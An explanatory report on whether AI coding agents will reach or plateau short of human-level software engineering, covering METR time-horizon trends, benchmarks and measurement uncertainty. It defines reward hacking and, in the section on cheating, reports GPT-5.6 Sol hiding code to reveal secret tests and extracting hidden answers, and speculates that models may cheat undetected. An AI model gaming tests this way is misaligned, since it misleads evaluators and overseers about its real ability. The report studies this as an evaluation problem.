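# Will AI progress in software engineering stall short of human level?

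## What would human-level software engineering be, and what would count as a plateau?

Software engineering is the work of building computer programs that other people depend on, and of keeping those programs running as needs, laws and machines change. Language models, the AI systems that produce text and code, now do a growing part of this work. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) dates most engineers' first encounter with them to 2021, when GitHub released Copilot, a tool that suggested the next line or function as a programmer typed. Five years later, many engineers work with a coding agent, which is a language model that reads files, runs commands and tests, and edits code in a loop as it works on a codebase (all the source code behind a product). Such agents may keep improving until companies can build and maintain software without engineers, or they may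 stop short of that. People who argue about which will happen often mean different things by "human level" and "plateau", so both terms need defining first.

### What engineers do besides writing code

*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six groups of activities, and writing new code is in one of them. Its senior author, the MIT computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama, complained in MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) that popular accounts shrink the field to "the undergrad programming part", in which a programmer is given the specification of a small function and implements it. Another group is changing code that already works, by refactoring it (tidying its structure without altering what it does), moving it to a new language or version, or making it run faster. Engineers also write tests, search for security holes,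 and track down and repair bugs. They document the code, review changes that colleagues propose and answer questions about how a system works. They set up accounts, configuration files and the scripts that build and release the product. For a few critical systems, they prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires.

Some of these jobs are very large. Gu and colleagues cite a move from one version of the Scala programming language to the next that took a year, and note that companies still run more than 220 billion lines of COBOL, a language from 1959, partly because replacing it is so risky. The activities are also difficult in different ways. A refactoring may take little ingenuity but require changes throughout a codebase, while a short piece of code that several processors run at once can take a lot of ingenuity.

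The list covers work on code, but engineers do other work too. In Bhati's outline of a traditional project, analysts and customers first agree on what to build, design follows, and after release engineers on call handle complaints and urgent fixes. Alenezi (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, draws on three classic writers to argue that these parts of the job are central. Ian Sommerville defined the discipline as covering all aspects of software production. Fred Brooks held that most of the difficulty lies in the problem itself, where better tools cannot remove it. Peter Naur thought that a project's lasting asset is the understanding its programmers share, which decays when they leave. Alenezi concludes that automating the production of code does not by itself automate software engineering. This is clearly true of a tool that completes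 lines. For an agent that can read the whole codebase, its history and the team's messages, it depends on whether the agent can form the kind of understanding Naur described, and none of the three classic arguments was about such an agent.

### Three levels

*Task-level parity* means matching a skilled person who is new to the project on a self-contained, well-specified task. A newcomer is the right comparison because a model starts from roughly the same position, with general skill and written instructions. *Job-level parity* means matching an experienced employee across an engineer's whole job, including unclear requirements and maintenance. *Full automation* means that no human engineers are involved in specifying, building, checking or maintaining software.

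Suppose an online shop with a fifteen-year-old codebase wants to let customers pay in three monthly instalments. A ticket, or written work request, specifies a function that divides an order into three charges, sends each to the payment company on the right date, and never charges a customer twice if the connection drops and the program tries again. The ticket lists the files to change and includes tests, one of which checks that €100 is split into 33.33, 33.33 and 33.34. An agent reads the files, writes the function, runs the tests, corrects a rounding error and finishes within an hour, while a good contractor might have taken two days. The agent has reached task-level parity on this ticket.

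An engineer who had spent six years at the shop would have begun by asking what happens to the later instalments if a customer returns half the order. The engineer would also know that the finance department's nightly report assumes one payment per order, and that the script behind it is in another repository and has no tests. Customers from a firm the shop bought years ago use a separate checkout, which whoever wrote the ticket had forgotten. In some countries instalments may count as consumer credit, so somebody should talk to the lawyers before anyone writes code. The engineer would then release the feature to 1% of customers, watch for failed payments, and switch it off at two in the morning if the charges went wrong. Two years later, the engineer would rewrite part of it when the payment company withdrew the interface it relied on. An agent that completes the task, with code that passes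 every test in the ticket, still fails at the job if that code corrupts the nightly report.

The agent in this example might handle the rest of the work too if it had access to the finance script and could ask the lawyers questions. The ticket's tests don't check whether it would, so a high score on tickets is weak evidence for or against an agent's ability to do the whole job.

Full automation describes how companies operate, and it does not simply follow from job-level parity. A bank with agents as able as its engineers might still keep the engineers, because a regulator wants a named person to answer for failures or because the agents cost more. A small firm might manage without engineers while its agents were still worse than a good employee, if they were cheap enough to rebuild a faulty program from scratch each time. In both cases, customers and managers would still say what they wanted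 the software to do.

### How a coding agent is made and run

A developer starts with a vast collection of text and source code and a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The developer trains the network by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of text and adjusting the values to improve its predictions. The computation this takes is part of the model's *training compute*. After this training, the network can plausibly continue a half-written program but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks, so the developer trains it further on examples of requests and good responses.

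The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at fixing a bug and four pass the project's tests. Training then makes the steps in those four attempts more likely. The method suits programming because much of programming consists of *verifiable tasks*, whose results a program can quickly mark right or wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration on its measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and where the AI companies had focused their training. The method's weakness is that it strengthens any behaviour that scores well, so a model that passes a test by rewriting it gets full marks. Researchers call this kind of behaviour *reward hacking*.

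After training, the values normally stay fixed. Running the model on a task takes *inference compute*, which the user or the developer pays for each time. Using more of it often gives a better result, because the model can reason for longer before it answers, or make several attempts and have another program pick the best.

A model by itself only puts out text. Ordinary software around it turns the text into action:

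1. The software gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools, such as opening a file, editing it or running the tests.
2. The model puts out a command that uses one of the tools.
3. The software carries out the command, usually on a computer sealed off from anything important, and adds the result to the text.
4. The model runs again on the longer text and puts out the next command. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on time or money.

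Bhati credits a Princeton group with finding that the design of these commands matters as much as the model's size. Other layers of software divide a project among several agents, set what each agent may access, and store notes from one session to the next. The notes matter for the comparison with employees because the model's values do not change in use. Whatever an agent worked out about the shop's nightly report on Monday is lost by Tuesday unless the software saved it somewhere the agent will look.

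*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports on the latest tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In late 2026, the best agents can finish well-specified tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. This length is the agents' *time horizon*: the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at METR. At the level of the job, however, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees when tested on tasks from Epoch's own work.

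### Two kinds of plateau

In a *capability plateau*, AI systems stop getting better at software work, or improve so slowly that they stay below job-level parity for many years. In a *deployment plateau*, AI systems keep getting better, but the share of engineering work done without people stops rising.

At the online shop, a capability plateau would mean that each year's new model still wrote the instalment function but missed the nightly report. Under a deployment plateau, new models would catch the report, then the refunds, then the second checkout, but an engineer would still read every change before it went live. One likely cause of a deployment plateau is the time human review takes. Bhati points out that if an agent can produce ten plausible changes in an hour, review limits the whole process. A better model lifts that limit only if people trust it enough to review less.

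A plateau in what models can do and a plateau in the share of work they do require separate evidence. Steady engineer headcount at a company does not show that AI has stopped improving, nor do rising test scores show that those jobs will soon disappear. The two plateaus can also come years apart. If models stopped improving tomorrow, the share of work they did would probably keep growing for some time as companies learned to use them.

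### Why early growth does not reveal a ceiling

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. For example, a time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. S-shaped growth starts the same way, then slows as it nears a ceiling and levels off. In the usual equations, where *y* is the quantity, *r* its initial growth rate and *K* the ceiling, exponential growth proceeds at the rate *r* × *y* and S-shaped growth at *r* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*K*). While *y* is a small fraction of *K*, the factor (1 − *y*/*K*) is close to 1 and the two curves nearly coincide.

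They stay close for longer than one might expect. Take an S-shaped quantity that starts out doubling every four months:

| Stage of growth | Time the doubling takes |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% of the ceiling | 4.1 months |
| From 10% to 20% | 4.7 months |
| From 25% to 50% | 6.3 months |
| From 50% to 100% | never complete |

So when the quantity is at a fifth of its ceiling, it has little more than two doublings left, but its most recent doubling took only about three weeks longer than its first. Measurements of AI ability are too rough to detect a change that small. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of one model from early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than three doublings.

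A visible slowdown can mislead as well. Scores on a test level off once models solve nearly all of its tasks, which is called *saturation*, however fast the models are improving. One training method may also stop producing gains just as another starts to, and a series of S-curves, each starting before the last has levelled off, can look like one long exponential. Since the same trend line is consistent with both a plateau and continued progress, the answer depends on what might cause a ceiling and how near it is.

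### The dispute

People who expect progress to continue point to how fast it has been and what is driving it. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March 2026 that software forecasts made seven weeks earlier already felt "much too conservative". Developers are still adding computing power and improving their methods, and AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The update forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team if it could not have both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher working under human supervision. On this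 view, the refunds, the lawyers and the nightly report are just longer, less tidy tasks than the ticket, and models will come to do them as they came to do shorter ones.

Sceptics reply that the record comes from the wrong kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend on tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the tasks agents reliably complete there are far shorter than the trend implies, and that the gap is growing. Tests and reinforcement learning both favour work that a program can mark. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, and much of an experienced engineer's value lies in such work. Some sceptics add that computing power and the money for it cannot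 keep growing at the present pace. Others accept that the models will keep improving and doubt only that they will replace engineers. Alenezi expects that as code becomes abundant, engineers will be valued for saying what the software is for, judging the result and taking responsibility for it.

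## How fast have AI systems improved at software tasks?

METR's plot of AI models' time horizons against their release dates is the chart that both sides of this dispute argue about most. METR has rebuilt the chart's task set twice since March 2025 because the newest models were succeeding at most of the tasks, and its estimate of how long time horizons take to double has fallen from about seven months to under four. Researchers using quite different measures of software ability have also found steep gains.

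### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. They have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and they try to finish as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one engineer one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed while checking that the task worked.

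METR then gives each task to an agent six times. Each run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A program scores the result. To catch reward hacking, METR also uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide how to score them. Evaluating one model takes roughly a thousand runs and at least a week or two.

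From these results METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and ln is the natural logarithm. Fitting the curve means finding the *h* and *β* that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *P* is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The value of *β* sets how sharply *P* falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve depends on logarithms, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty.

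For example, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Those two points imply a *β* of about 0.8. On the resulting curve, GPT-5 has about a 95% chance of success on a task that takes a person four minutes and about a 27% chance on one that takes eight hours.

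These percentages are averages over many tasks. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a two-hour horizon can therefore succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, and an agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. METR also requires each task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could each take one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

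### From minutes to a working week

METR first published the trend in March 2025, in a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues. The accompanying post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. The best models at the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour. METR concluded that if the trend held for another two to four years, agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks.

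The post also noted that growth looked faster in the data from 2024 and 2025 alone, but only a few models came out in that period. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days for that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

In January 2026 METR replaced part of its task suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a set of 228 tasks, up from 170, with 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR ran 14 models on the new suite and recalculated the trend:

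| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The new-suite figure for the whole period since 2019 uses the old estimates for the earliest models, which METR did not run again.)

In both columns, the doubling time shortens as older models are dropped, as it would if progress were accelerating. It also shortens across the rows, from the old task suite to the new one. METR's new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper, which shortens the doubling time. The doubling time has fairly clearly shortened since 2023, but by how much depends a good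 deal on which tasks METR uses. The 95% confidence interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days.

A few weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 nearly exhausted the new suite as well. Cotra, who put its horizon at about 12 hours, counted 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. To locate the point where an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. It had few for Opus 4.6, which is why the 12-hour estimate had such a wide interval. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. At that point it had no horizons for two other new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

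*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, released on 20 November, which include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites. As Faisal reports, the time horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models that have reached about a working week. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure is rougher than the one-hour figure from 2025.

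A simple calculation gives a similar pace. The horizon grew from one hour in March 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026, which is 5.3 doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.8 months. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would now be about seven hours. METR had expected AI systems to reach week-long tasks in two to four years, but they did so in under two.

The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, may be a sign of slowing, since METR calculated 89 days in January for models since 2024. An early 2026 post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had argued that the fast pace would probably ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute, because developers could then no longer scale it up faster than everything else. That argument could still be right, but the gap between 89 and 110 days is poor evidence for it, because METR moved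 the same figure by 20 days in January mainly by changing the tasks, and it changed them again in November.

### From a working week to a working year

A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour horizon is a fifty-fold increase, and the number of doublings in it is log₂(2,000/40), or about 5.6. How long that takes depends on which doubling time one uses:

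| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to 2,000 hours | Date, counting from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, January suite | 16 to 17 months | Spring 2028 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 20 months | Summer 2028 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, January suite | 24 months | Late 2028 |
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 39 months | Early 2030 |

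Forecasts of when AI will reach a given time horizon depend more on the doubling time than on the current horizon. METR pointed out in 2025 that if all its horizon measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast dates would shift by only about two years. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same error would shift them by one year. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is 20 hours rather than 40, AI would reach a year-long horizon in late 2028 instead of summer 2028.

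All four dates assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, which requires the causes of past growth, such as larger training runs and better methods, to continue or be replaced. They also assume that each doubling is equally hard, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that it was much easier for models to raise their horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

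Success half the time is also a low standard for a year's work. GPT-5's horizon at 50% success was about five and a half times as long as its horizon at 80%. If that ratio still holds, then at the current pace agents would reach 80% success on year-long tasks in spring 2029, about nine months after they reach 50%. METR finds similar trends at both levels and expects the same at higher ones, but it does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

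The kind of task stays the same as the time horizon grows. A 2,000-hour horizon would still mean task-level parity, but on tasks as large as building the online shop's whole payment system from a complete written specification.

Since S-shaped growth starts out looking exponential, one might ask why METR does not fit an S-curve and read off the ceiling. METR answers that it has seen no sign of the growth slowing, and that without one, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. (It has also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that shoots up to infinity at a fixed date, and an exponential fits much better than either.)

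The data provide little evidence about a distant ceiling, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose growth is S-shaped, the horizon is now 40 hours, and the first doublings took 3.6 months.

- With a ceiling of 40,000 hours, or twenty working years, the latest doubling would have taken less than a day longer than the first.
- With a ceiling of 400 hours, or ten working weeks, it would have taken about 8% longer, a difference of eight or nine days.
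- With a ceiling of 80 hours, or two working weeks, it would have taken 58% longer, or 5.7 months instead of 3.6.

METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends about a fifth above and below its estimate. A ceiling at tasks that take two weeks would imply a slowdown of 58%, which would probably have shown up by now, so the steady trend is evidence against a ceiling that low. The trend is compatible with agents levelling off at ten weeks or at twenty years, because a ten-week ceiling would imply a slowdown of only 8%, which is too small to detect.

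### Tests with a top score

Most coding tests are scored as a percentage, so scores cannot keep doubling. In the best known, SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a real bug report from an open-source project, along with the code as it stood at the time, and must fix the bug so that the project's own tests pass. Aaron Staley, a commenter in the thread tdo started, put the best score at about 64% in April 2025 and 75% that August.

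Further gains in percentage points were bound to shrink. At 64%, an agent solves 1.8 tasks for each one it fails, and at 75% it solves three. If that ratio kept growing by the same factor every four months, the score would rise to 84%, then 90%, then 94%. The gains would fall from 11 points to 4 even though the agents were improving as steadily as before.

METR converted SWE-bench Verified results into time horizons, using estimates of how long each repair would take a person. Measured this way, time horizons doubled in under three months, faster than on METR's own tasks. METR suspected that the estimates were partly responsible, because they left out the time a person needs to get to know the codebase, which makes up most of a short job but little of a long one. This made short tasks look shorter than they were, so the range of task lengths looked wider and models seemed to move through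 it faster.

Newer tests leave more room for improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports scores on the firm's Coding Agent Index as of September. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 70. GPT-6 Astra scored 67, about the same as three other recent models and only two points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, an improvement that a score for correct answers doesn't measure. The small gain and the similar scores across companies could indicate a plateau, but a comparison of two models from one company covers too short a period to establish a trend.

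### Rebuilding whole programs

Fixing one bug is a small job, and many coding tests allow an agent to spend only $1 to $10 on each task. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR released in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), is meant to find the largest program an agent can build by itself. The agent has to recreate an existing program without access to its source code or the internet. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees. The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters, which run code written in other languages.

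The most striking result in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of tools for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI-written versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed only on an unusual case in a rarely used command.

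In working hours, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours, far beyond the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model. One likely reason for the gap is that MirrorCode tasks suit agents unusually well. The original program determines what every output should be, so the agent never has to guess what a customer wanted. Each wrong output also points to something specific to fix, so a long job can become a series of small corrections. METR's horizon is an average over a wider mix of tasks.

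Memorisation may also have helped the models, since the target programs are open source and their code was probably in the training data. Epoch AI checked for this and found that models solved some programs they did not appear to have memorised and failed on some that they did appear to have memorised. It concludes that memorisation does not explain most of the results but cannot rule out that it contributed.

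Progress on MirrorCode has been quick. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score at release, 56%, but that every model failed on the most complex programs. The developers said in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The most complex programs may need much longer runs. On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human help, and the run cost $2,600.

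Epoch AI has since made the public ranking harder by dropping the smallest programs, and it now allows up to ten billion tokens per attempt. New scores therefore cannot be compared with the 56%, and a trend in them will take some time to appear.

Developers have also given agents large projects outside any benchmark. Cotra mentions a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run) and the conversion of a very large game, each of which would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people had expected and better than the agents' measured horizons implied. A C compiler is close to an ideal project for an agent, because a published standard defines the language and existing compilers show the right result for almost any input. Projects like these also tend to become known because they worked, so they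 are better evidence of what agents can do at their best than of how often they succeed.

### Looking for a slowdown

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, with a separate version for software engineering, to track progress after individual tests saturate. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports software scores of 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 164 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra leads on the general scale, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, so even among the newest models, the one that leads in mathematics does not lead in software. These scores compare models at one moment and do not show whether either company's progress is speeding up or slowing down.

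An earlier Epoch AI analysis looked at change over time and found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning code. Epoch AI thinks this may be because the test gives models no outside tools, a setup that developers had not been focusing on in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering), too little to detect a change in pace with any confidence. In any case, scores can keep rising without accelerating, so this result does not show a plateau.

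The highest recent estimate is from METR, which found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Even the bottom of that range would be a modest speed-up. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

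None of these measures shows software ability levelling off, although growth from June to October 2026 looks much slower in the internal OpenAI data that Naam uses.

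## How far can the time-horizon trend be trusted?

METR's time horizons have become less certain as agents have improved, because few of its tasks are too hard for the newest models, and it has timed people on even fewer of those. A constant error in the horizons shifts forecast dates by only a few months, but an error that grows with task length is more serious, because agents could seem to keep improving after they had stopped.

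### Too few long tasks

When models saturate an ordinary test, their scores bunch together near the maximum. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation widens its confidence interval instead, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6.

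By February 2026, a single task could greatly change a model's measured time horizon. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one might have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. His colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The method of analysis also began to matter more. In March, a research note by Alexander Barry for METR (2026) described a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from being too extreme. Fixing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

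The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because most are estimates. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and on six of 14 in the previous suite. The hardest tasks took people about 30 hours, which is partly why METR calls time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

Measuring longer tasks properly is expensive. Lee notes that METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, which would bring the cost to about $32,000 or more. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to take part.

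The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 partly solve the problem, because the newest agents fail at some of them and having more long tasks narrows the estimates. After METR enlarged its suite in January, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates, and such figures often change. In January METR revised the human times of 26 of the 155 tasks it kept. METR can therefore see where GPT-6 Astra starts to fail, but it knows only roughly how long tasks at that point take humans.

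### When the agent cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the January suite and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. On one task the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. On another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

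| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting runs in which a model cheated as failures can understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three resulting estimates robust.

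The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the current pace. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable judgement about one model, but METR used the trend to interpret the measurement, so the measurement cannot also be used to test the trend.

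Cheating could bias the trend in either direction. If models cheat more each year and METR catches them, their recorded horizons could level off while their ability keeps growing. Their recorded horizons could also keep growing after their ability has levelled off, if they learn to cheat without being caught.

### Errors in the human times

METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact, although that time may come from only a handful of attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. METR also ignores failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. If two engineers finish in three hours and a third gives up after ten, the task is probably longer than three hours. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to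 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by a factor *k*, then all the horizons are too long by *k* as well, and the ratio between this year's horizon and last year's stays the same. With a doubling time *D*, the date of a milestone shifts by

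*D* × log₂ *k*

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date by a little over four months. A 20% error, like the one METR corrected in March, shifts it by about five weeks.

This argument fails if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler raises one possible error of this kind, that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, and has asked METR for the data needed to test it. If METR did this, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary engineer, and real progress would be faster than the trend.

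Estimated times could cause the opposite error. Suppose the one-hour horizon of March 2025 is right, but the people who estimated how long the week-long tasks take guessed double the true times. Agents would then have gone from one hour to 20 hours in 20 months, doubling every 4.6 months. At that rate they would reach a 2,000-hour horizon in mid-2029 instead of summer 2028.

### Is each doubling an equal step?

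Even perfect human times would leave open whether a task that takes a person ten times as long is always harder for an AI by the same amount. METR's curve assumes that it is. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models with item-response theory, a method developed for exams that estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. In their version, a model's chance of success *P* on a task is roughly

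ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* × *θ*

where *α* is the model's ability, *θ* is the task's difficulty and *β* is the same for all models. They then plotted difficulty against human time. It rose steadily with the logarithm of the time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat.

In that range, a small gain in ability can therefore lengthen a model's horizon a great deal. The trend since 2023 starts with versions of GPT-4 that had horizons of about three and a half minutes, so its first three doublings were unusually easy. The flat stretch does not explain the fast growth since March 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon was already above it.

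One of Nguyen and Fithian's results supports the exponential trend. They rescaled their ability scores to compare them with METR's horizons and found the two series almost identical. METR's plot therefore seems to have tracked ability well even where human time was a poor guide to difficulty. But Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same pattern. If month-long tasks were barely harder than week-long ones, horizons would shoot up with little real improvement in the models. If they were much harder, horizons would stall even though models were still getting better.

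### From half the time to nearly always

A company would not let an agent change its payment system unsupervised if half the changes failed. For replacing engineers, the 80% or 99% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon. METR does not measure a 99% horizon, but a simple model gives a rough idea of it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. If its 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of succeeding on a task of length *t* is

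*P* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent succeeds on half the tasks of length *h*, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. One reason to expect this pattern is that a task is a series of steps, and a mistake at any step can cause the whole task to fail.

Solving for *t* gives *h* × log₂(1/*P*), so the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of it. An agent that completes a 40-hour task half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. A 69-fold increase in the horizon takes about 6.1 doublings, so at the current pace agents would become 99% reliable on week-long tasks about 22 months after becoming 50% reliable on them.

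GPT-5 does not quite fit. Its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, has since concluded that an agent's risk of failing probably falls as it gets further into a task. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, allows for this with one extra number, *κ*:

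*P* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*)

When *κ* is 1, this is the half-life model, and when *κ* is below 1, more of the risk comes early. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and GPT-5's two horizons give 0.67. The three curves make quite different predictions for GPT-5:

| | Half-life model | METR's logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
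| Success on a 4-minute task | 98% | 95% | 94% |
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
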